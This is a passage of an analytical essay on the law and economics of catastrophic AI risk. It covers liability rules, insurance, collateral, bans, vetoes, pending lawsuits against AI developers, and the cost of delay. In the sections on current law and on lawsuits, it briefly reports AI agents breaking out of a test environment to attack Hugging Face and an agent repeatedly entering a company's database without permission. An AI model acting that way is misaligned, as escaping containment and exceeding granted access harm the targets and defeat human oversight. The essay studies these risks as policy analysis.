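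For lawsuits, he preferred negligence to Weil's strict liability, partly because AI can benefit people who do not pay for it. Suppose a developer would earn $1 billion by publishing a model that finds flaws in software. Attackers would use it to do $3 billion of harm, but defenders would use it to prevent $8 billion. Under strict liability the developer would not publish it, although publication would bring society a net benefit of $6 billion. Under negligence, a court could find publication reasonable. Weil proposed handling such cases by subsidising the benefits separately instead of excusing the developer from liability for the harm.

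They also disagreed about what a court can call negligent. Weil argued that if no known precaution could have prevented a failure, a victim cannot show that the developer took too little care. Ramakrishnan replied that releasing the system may itself be negligent, just as a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too dangerous for anyone to use. He found no case in which a developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers had instead claimed that their precautions were reasonable.

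Ramakrishnan's third argument builds on Shavell's finding that a negligence rule can deter some people whom strict liability does not. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose system could do $200 billion of harm. The table shows what each level of safety would cost society, and what it would cost the developer under strict liability when the developer can lose at most $5 billion.

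| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | $0 | 2 percent | $4 billion | $100 million |
| **Basic** | $10 million | 1 percent | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| **Advanced** | $50 million | 0.5 percent | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| **Comprehensive** | $200 million | 0.1 percent | $400 million | $205 million |

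The comprehensive measures are best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic ones. Ramakrishnan thought negligence would give it a significant incentive to do more. The developer would take the advanced measures if they were enough to avoid liability, because it would then pay $50 million instead of $60 million. But damages alone would not make it take the comprehensive measures, even if the court correctly required them. Complying would cost $200 million, so the developer would still choose the basic measures and risk being sued.

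He also warned that liability can make developers less safe. A developer that tests for dangers creates evidence that a plaintiff can use against it. One that already owes more than it can pay has a reason to take further risks, because the profit might save it and it could not pay any added liability anyway. He suggested making developers pay extra damages if they fail to disclose harm or fail to hire independent auditors, and holding their directors personally liable for some catastrophes, but he doubted that these changes would be enough.

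Damages restrain governments even less. Weil (2024) pointed out in *The Limits of Liability* that governments are often immune from suit and that officials respond more to political pressure than to the prospect of paying damages. If a state took over the leading AI companies, liability would do little to make them careful.

### Liability on the nuclear model

The United States dealt with a similar problem when it wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators to buy insurance and limits how much they must pay after an accident. By 2024, each site needed $500 million of private insurance. If an accident cost more, the owners of all the country's reactors would have to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress would decide how to handle any further losses. The Three Mile Island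 accident in 1979 led to payments of only about $71 million, so it did not test the larger fund.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed liability rules for what he called critical AI occurrences, which cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. The developer would be strictly liable for the harm up to a fixed cap, and would have to insure against it. Liability would be exclusive, so victims could not sue anyone else, such as a business that used the system. Trout argued that this would reduce litigation and prevent one disaster from producing claims against many of an insurer's customers.

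Bankruptcy already limits what a developer can lose, so a cap favours it less than it may seem to. If a developer has $20 billion and must insure for $200 billion, victims of a huge accident can collect ten times as much as they could without the insurance. Trout doubted that raising the cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thought they would scale back their activity instead.

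But doing less may be the right response. Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, and releasing it is worth $5 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but an insurer that pays at most $200 billion would charge about $2 billion plus its expenses. The developer would release the system, although society would lose $5 billion on average.

Weil objected to the nuclear model for a similar reason. The model passes the largest losses to the public, which he thought acceptable only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. Regulators can require precautions against the losses that a nuclear plant's owner does not insure, because they know how to make a plant safe, but they do not yet know how to make the most advanced AI safe.

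In 2025 Benjamin Gil Friedman proposed that leading AI companies share the liability that remains when one of them cannot pay, much as reactor owners contribute after another owner's accident. If five companies had $20 billion each, victims could collect up to $100 billion instead of $20 billion. Each company would also have a reason to watch the others. But the company that caused the accident would still lose no more than its own $20 billion, and a careful company might go bankrupt because of a rival's mistake. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI, so the costs would be spread less widely than in the nuclear industry, which has more than 90 reactors.

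### Whether insurers would reduce the risk

Trout hoped that insurers would act partly as regulators. Nuclear insurers inspect plants and recommend improvements. The industry also has its own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which once got a utility's chief executive removed by telling his board and the government regulator about warnings he had ignored. Insurers of AI developers would have no past catastrophes from which to calculate premiums, so Trout expected them to study how such disasters might happen, monitor their customers and pay for safety research. They would have to pool their money to offer enough cover, which would make them less likely to compete by lowering their standards.

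Insurance can instead make a developer less careful, as with the insured utility in Shavell's example. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argued that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. Critics point to insurers that won customers by setting premiums too low, or that encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Trout concluded that requiring insurance only for catastrophes would be better than requiring it for every kind of AI accident. He favoured a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, and opposed letting a developer use an insurer that it alone owned. Trout works for an AI underwriting company, although it did not fund the research.

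Weil proposed combining insurance with licensing. A regulator would decide how much harm a system could do, and the developer could release it after buying enough insurance to cover that harm. The regulator would not have to decide whether the benefits justified the risk, because a developer that expected large benefits would be willing to pay a high premium. But van der Merwe and his co-authors warned that insurers might refuse to cover risks so large and uncertain, in which case the requirement would amount to a ban.

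Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, decides whether a company should bear a risk by asking who can reduce it and who can insure it. He gives financial advice as an example that fails this test, because a market crash hurts many clients at once and the adviser cannot prevent it. An AI developer has more control over its system than an adviser has over the market, but a catastrophe could also produce more claims at once than any insurer could pay.

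An insurer would never have to pay a claim for human extinction, because nobody would be left to make one. It therefore has no financial reason to include that risk in the premium. Even the premium for unlimited cover would leave out extinction risk, unless the insurer also had to pay the punitive damages Weil proposes for smaller accidents.

### Paying before the harm

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, suggested in 2023 that developers should have to pay for "apocalypse insurance". Despite the name, developers would pay people before any catastrophe, in proportion to the risk imposed on them. This is McCarthy's Direct Payment Rule applied to the whole world.

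If a life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would entitle each person to $10. A one-in-a-thousand chance would entitle each to $10,000, or $80 trillion altogether, which no company could pay. Unlike Weil's proposal, this one does not need a smaller accident to happen first. But like any charge on risk, it requires an estimate of the probability beforehand. It also gives nothing to future generations, and people who would not accept the risk at any price cannot stop the project.

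The state could require developers to post collateral, which they would lose if their systems caused a catastrophe that society survived. Collateral matters most when developers are racing each other. Suppose two developers compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each can either delay its release to run safety tests or skip the tests. Skipping them raises a developer's chance of winning by 40 percentage points whatever the other does, for an expected gain of $40 billion. It also adds a 1 percent chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe, which is $50 billion of expected harm.

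If each developer starts with $20 billion, even the winner could lose no more than $120 billion in damages. The extra risk costs it at most $1.2 billion, so both developers skip the tests. Neither ends up more likely to win than if both had waited. To change their decision through collateral alone, the state would need an amount C such that:

C × added chance of catastrophe > gain from skipping the tests

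Here, C must be more than $4 trillion. If skipping the tests added a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, $400 billion would be enough. Collateral is therefore most useful against large risks, or when developers gain little by rushing.

If setting money aside costs a developer 5 percent a year, keeping $400 billion as collateral also costs it $20 billion a year, even if nothing goes wrong. That expense could discourage it from entering the race at all, even when the risk is extinction, after which losing the collateral would no longer matter. But the annual cost encourages testing only if the state requires less collateral for a system that has passed the tests.

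### Current law

Existing liability law mostly concerns harm to individual victims. The European Union revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024, and member states must apply the new rules to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person injured by a defective system will not have to prove that the developer was negligent. She must still prove the defect and its link to her injury, but a court can presume either one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or the link is likely.

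The new directive also ends member states' option to cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries, so it differs from the nuclear model. But developers can usually escape liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence may protect them in the cases that worry Weil most, where an AI system behaves in a way nobody could have predicted.

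The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence easier to prove. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect governments and the European Parliament to agree. National law still governs negligence claims.

In the United States, Ramakrishnan finds that negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, because no state court has settled whether software is a product. Many early lawsuits concern people who killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed one of these cases, against Character Technologies, to go ahead. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle it and four related cases.

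California no longer lets defendants avoid liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. Another California law lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced AI to adopt safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both states enforce these safety laws through civil penalties, which do not compensate victims, and neither law requires developers to insure against a catastrophe. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would let people sue AI developers under rules based on product liability.

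These laws offer limited help to an organisation when an AI agent enters its computers without permission, as happened in several incidents in 2026. (An agent is an AI system that can carry out a series of actions by itself.) Ramakrishnan considers a model that repeatedly gets into a company's database without damaging it, so the company has to spend heavily on investigating the intrusions and protecting itself. He finds that tort law gives the company no claim for this expense. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal statute, prohibits unauthorised access to computers, but it is doubtful that an AI model can violate it. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could use the statute to define a new duty for developers. The European directive would not help the company either, because only individuals can claim under it.

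This gap would also weaken Weil's proposal, because his formula makes punitive damages proportional to the victim's compensable loss. If a court values that loss at zero, the punitive award is zero too, even if the intrusion showed that the same system could have caused a catastrophe.

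## Consent, injunctions and bans for catastrophic AI risk

If damages cannot deter an AI catastrophe, the remaining option is to stop people from building or releasing a dangerous model. The law could give each person at risk or a public body the power to block the model, or it could forbid the model outright. Bans differ in whether public agreement could lift them.

| Protection | Who can stop the model | When development may go ahead |
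|---|---|---|
| **Individual veto** | Anyone at risk | When everyone agrees |
| **Public veto** | A regulator, court or international agency | When that body approves |
| **Ban that consent could lift** | Whoever enforces the ban | When enough of the public agrees |
| **Ban that consent could not lift** | Whoever enforces the ban | Never, or only when evidence shows it is safe |

Giving every person a veto would amount to a permanent ban, because 8 billion people would almost certainly never all agree. Serious proposals therefore use the other three protections, sometimes combining them.

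### The Statement on Superintelligence and other proposals

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence. The Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The Institute reported more than 15,000 signatures on launch day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right.

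Public consent is necessary to lift this ban, but not sufficient. The ban would stay if 90 percent of people wanted superintelligence but scientists still disagreed about its safety, or if scientists were satisfied but the public was not. The text does not define "strong" buy-in or specify which public has to give it.

Under licensing, a regulator has to approve each model, so the regulator holds the veto. Whether this is better than a ban depends on how well the regulator can recognise dangerous models. Suppose 1 model in 100 would cause a catastrophe costing $5 trillion, while each of the others would bring $30 billion of benefits. Without any control, the average model does $20.3 billion of net harm. If a regulator blocks 90 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly blocks 20 percent of the safe ones, the average becomes a net benefit of about $18.8 billion, while a ban would yield no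 net benefit. But if the regulator caught only half of the dangerous models, licensing would do $1.2 billion of net harm per model, and the ban would be better.

A treaty could bind governments instead, for example by making each of them forbid training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. The governments could lift the ban by agreeing to raise the limit, without asking their citizens. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord, a philosopher, argues that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. He expects increasingly capable systems to make the danger visible, whereas people now have to extrapolate to see it. He thinks an immediate deal on AI that improves itself would be harder to reach.

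### What people say they would accept

The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* criticizes companies for pursuing superintelligence without "broad public consent". The institute had polled 2,000 American adults shortly before. According to a comment on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. About 64 percent thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it had been proven safe and controllable.

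With 2,000 respondents, chance would rarely move such a figure by more than 2 or 3 percentage points. The question's wording is a bigger problem. The 64 percent includes both people who would be satisfied by proof of safety and people who would refuse anyway, and only the first group would ever agree to lift a ban. The question also left out what people might lose by waiting. Someone who wants proof of safety might still accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster in return for a cure for her illness.

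The poll is good evidence that most Americans had not agreed to the existing pace of development. It cannot measure the consent of everyone at risk, because American adults are about 3 percent of the world's population.

### Who can halt a model in December 2026

The European Commission has the strongest regulatory power to halt a model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model and require the provider to reduce a risk if the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk in the Union. Where necessary and appropriate, it can also tell the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and it does not have to prove that a catastrophe is likely before taking either step.

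This is a public veto, but it applies after a model reaches the European market. Developers do not need a licence before release, and the Act generally does not cover research and testing before a model goes on sale. A company could therefore withdraw a model from Europe and keep training it or selling it elsewhere.

A provider that ignores the Commission faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum is €1.5 billion. If withdrawing the model would cost €4 billion, the company would save money by paying the fine once. The threat of further fines makes this less attractive, but a capped fine can allow a company to pay to disobey an order, as a small penalty for theft would allow people to pay to steal.

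No American state regulator has a comparable power under the main frontier AI laws. Under SB 53, California's law on safety plans and incident reports, the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but officials cannot order a developer to withdraw a model because it is dangerous. A developer that follows the law's procedures can release a model even if critics consider the release reckless.

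New York's legislature originally passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped this prohibition, came closer to California's law, and is not yet in force as of December 2026. So in both states, anyone who wants to halt a model has to rely on a judge applying older, more general law.

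### Pauses that developers can end

Developers sometimes stop voluntarily. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused training its most capable models. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), the company said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. This may have reduced the danger, but OpenAI decided when to stop and will decide whether the safeguards are good enough. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, OpenAI still holds the entitlement to train and is choosing not to use it.

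The White House accord of September 2026 did not change that. According to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), the accord asked companies to set up internal controls, use outside evaluators and auditors, and meet regularly to establish safety standards. The accord is voluntary. An auditor who discovers a danger can warn the company's directors, but has no legal power under the accord to stop a release if they disagree.

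A company that wants to pause may also fear that its rivals will overtake it. They could all agree to pause together, but competitors who agree to limit what they produce may be breaking antitrust law. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* describes a suit that accuses the companies of illegally agreeing to coordinate a slowdown. The plaintiffs are AI users, who could lose from slower improvement. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge in California refused to separate the claims against SpaceXAI from the rest of the case. The ruling did not decide whether the alleged deal was illegal. But the suit gives developers a reason to want a public rule, since obeying a law that slows everyone down is safer for them than making a private agreement.

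### Lawsuits to stop AI development

In *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, published by Scientific American, a plaintiff in Hawaii accused OpenAI of failing to warn people about known risks, designing its systems negligently and creating a public nuisance. A public nuisance interferes with a right that the whole community shares, as the smell and flies from Spur's feedlot did. State governments then brought larger cases.

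Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 under consumer protection and public nuisance law. Much of the complaint concerned harm to children. In September the state asked for a temporary order that would forbid OpenAI to develop any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. The order would be a public veto much like licensing, but would apply to only one company. In its motion, the state cited technology leaders' calls for government action and wrote, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." Ulysses asked to be tied, so the comparison fits only if OpenAI wants the order. The company replied that it would work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

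Eight more states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), they want penalties, changes to ChatGPT, and a ban on developing models that can improve themselves unless the company can ensure that these are aligned with human values. OpenAI could have this ban lifted by showing that it would meet that condition, but not by getting the public's consent.

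The broadest case began on 12 November, when four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco. Athrappully reports that they want an immediate injunction against developing or deploying any system more capable than a company's best current model. According to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*, the injunction would also stop work on AI that keeps improving itself without human oversight.

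The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law, which lets private parties seek an injunction but not damages. They must show they have lost money or property. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports their claim that the danger forced them to divert resources from other work. This claim has some precedent, because the California Supreme Court accepted a similar kind of loss in 2023, in a doctors' association's suit against the insurer Aetna.

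They can also point to harm that has already happened. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The complaint cites a filing in which Anthropic said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. This supports the argument that damages are inadequate.

It is harder to show that the next model is dangerous enough to forbid. The plaintiffs quote the companies' leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. They also allege that the companies know of no reliable way to control these systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. But Amodei's figure covers the whole future of AI and includes outcomes other than extinction. If the danger were spread evenly over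 20 successive models, each would add a risk of about 1.4 percent. The danger might instead come almost entirely from the last few models, and then stopping the next one would directly prevent little harm.

The attack on Hugging Face supports a narrow order, such as requiring developers to isolate agents during tests, more clearly than it supports a freeze. A freeze would also raise practical problems. A judge would have to decide whether a model that is better at programming but worse at biology is "more capable". If each company were limited to the capability of its own best model, the company ahead when the order took effect would stay ahead.

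The non-profits could also settle the case, dropping it in return for promises about safety without asking the others at risk. In *Boomer*, neighbours who sold their consent gave up protection for their own land. Here, a few organisations would be bargaining over a danger to everyone, although their own legal injury is a diversion of resources.

As of mid-November, the Florida judge had not ruled on the state's motion, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The non-profits' case had just begun, and none of the claims had been proven at trial.

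### Paying developers to stop

Governments could also pay developers to stop, as Germany paid coal plant owners to close their plants. Suppose five developers each expect to earn $100 billion by building superintelligence, and preventing it is worth $2 trillion to everyone else. Paying them $500 billion in total would leave both sides better off. But stopping four achieves little if the fifth continues. Once four have agreed to accept $100 billion each on condition that all five stop, the fifth can demand up to $1.6 trillion.

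A compensated injunction avoids this hold-out because developers cannot refuse it. They could still exaggerate what they would have earned, and a forecast of profits from superintelligence would be harder to check than the market value of a farm.

As with the explosives store, buyouts would attract new entrants, because researchers who leave a company after a buyout take their knowledge with them. Suppose they could start a credible rival for $2 billion and had a 10 percent chance of receiving $100 billion to close it. They would expect to gain $8 billion even if their models never earned anything. Payments would therefore have to come with a cut-off date and a ban on new entrants. The ban would provide most of the protection, and the payments would mainly make it easier for existing developers to accept.

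In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) proposes a related payment in which the winner of the race shares the prize with the loser. If first place is worth $100 billion and second place nothing, each developer gains $100 billion by winning instead of losing. If the winner gives up 40 percent, it keeps $60 billion and the loser gets $40 billion, so winning is worth only $20 billion more than losing. The developers then have less reason to skip safety tests. But Tan's game has only two players, both already in the race. If anyone could join, a $40 billion prize for second place would encourage more developers to enter.

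### The cost of delay

If superintelligence would save lives, then stopping it by any method means that some people die who would have lived. Bostrom (2026), a philosopher known for his earlier warnings about superintelligence, compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. The condition is ordinary ageing and disease, which will kill nearly everyone now alive. His paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist.

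In his simplest model, launching superintelligence can increase life expectancy even if there is a 97 percent chance that it kills everyone. Suppose a person has 40 years left and could expect 1,400 if all went well, because ageing would no longer kill her. If p is the chance of catastrophe, launching gives her more expected years when:

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any p below about 97 percent. But with p near that limit she would almost certainly die at once, and the average gives the thousandth extra year the same weight as the first. If she cares only about reaching 100 more years, the limit falls to 60 percent, or 40 percent for a 20-year-old with 60 years left. Bostrom's later models allow for diminishing value, safety research and people's preference for benefits that come sooner, and he concludes that high risks are still often worth taking.

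The value of a temporary halt depends on how much safer it makes the eventual launch. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75 percent, die each year. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay benefits people now alive only if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. The table assumes that the risk starts at 20 percent and gives the share of people alive today who survive both the wait and the launch.

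| Length of delay | Research halves the risk every five years | The risk does not fall |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 80 percent | 80 percent |
| **5 years** | 87 percent | 77 percent |
| **10 years** | 88 percent | 74 percent |
| **20 years** | 84 percent | 68 percent |
| **30 years** | 77 percent | 62 percent |

A delay of about ten years is best if research makes progress, but otherwise every year of delay leads to more deaths. Supporters of a halt therefore need to explain what people will learn during it, and opponents need to explain why people would learn as much without one.

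Delay also does less harm if less dangerous AI can produce some of the same cures. The Statement on Superintelligence would allow such systems. If they prevented half the deaths, a year's delay would need to reduce the risk by only about 0.38 percentage points. Counting future generations also favours longer delays, because extinction would prevent all their lives, while most of them would be born after the delay ended.

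In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that he did not consider this narrow view of ethics correct overall, but thought it could be one part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom called the resulting position abhorrent under present circumstances. He was 58 and worried that AI might kill him before he reached 65.

The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A surgeon operates on a patient who has agreed, and another patient with the same illness may refuse. Launching superintelligence would affect people whether or not they had agreed. An 80-year-old with a fatal illness might reasonably want to go ahead while a healthy 20-year-old wants to wait, and no launch date would give both what they want.

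Bostrom favours reaching advanced capabilities quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". That pause would require someone with the power to halt a finished model when stopping is most expensive for its developer. His argument is therefore a stronger objection to an early ban than to a public veto over release.

### Developers who continue elsewhere

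A national ban may achieve little if foreign developers carry on. Tan analyses a race in which a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally. Suppose the winner gains $100 billion and deployment has a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs each side D. If a rival will deploy anyway, a developer that waits expects to lose 0.1 × D, while one that deploys first expects $100 billion − 0.1 × D. Deploying first is better by $100 billion however large D is, because the developer faces the same expected loss from a catastrophe either way. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which competitors deploy despite an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

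This is a reason to prefer an agreement that binds both sides. If D is $2 trillion and each side has an even chance of winning, each has an expected loss of $150 billion from racing, but neither loses anything if both stop. The agreement must be enforceable, because each side could gain by cheating if it thought the catastrophe would happen anyway. Tan warns that checking each other's research becomes less effective near the end of the race, when one side might rush ahead and finish before the other can respond.

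The model assumes that the rival will deploy at about the same time and with the same risk. A country whose developers are two years ahead could halt them for a year without losing first place, and the extra year might produce better safety methods. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, which conflicts with Ord's expectation that visible danger will make agreement easier. OpenAI's pause after its agents attacked Hugging Face is some evidence for Ord's view, though a pause that one company can end is a much weaker commitment than a treaty between rivals.

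### The power to say no

Whoever holds a veto over AI could abuse it. A government might approve models from friendly companies and block their competitors' models, or forbid private development while its own military kept developing AI. Athrappully reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objected in August 2026 to the idea that safety requires an extreme concentration of power. He wanted individuals to direct AI systems towards their own goals.

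Leaving developers free also concentrates power, because a few companies then decide what risks everyone else must bear. The power to block a model is less dangerous than the power to build one, because a regulator that can only block models cannot use superintelligence to rule anyone. A government that controls the regulator might still be able to build its own superintelligence, so a ban would need to cover government laboratories too.

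Lawmakers can limit a public veto by publishing the standard of proof, allowing appeals and dividing the power. Suppose two regulators must both approve a model, and each approves 10 percent of dangerous models and blocks 20 percent of safe ones. If their mistakes are independent, together they approve 1 percent of dangerous models but block 36 percent of safe ones. With the figures in the licensing example, requiring the second approval slightly lowers the average net benefit per model, from $18.8 billion to $18.5 billion, and no single regulator could approve a dangerous model to favour its developer. But either one could still block a safe model for political reasons. If both relied on the same faulty test, the second approval would add delay without catching more dangerous models.
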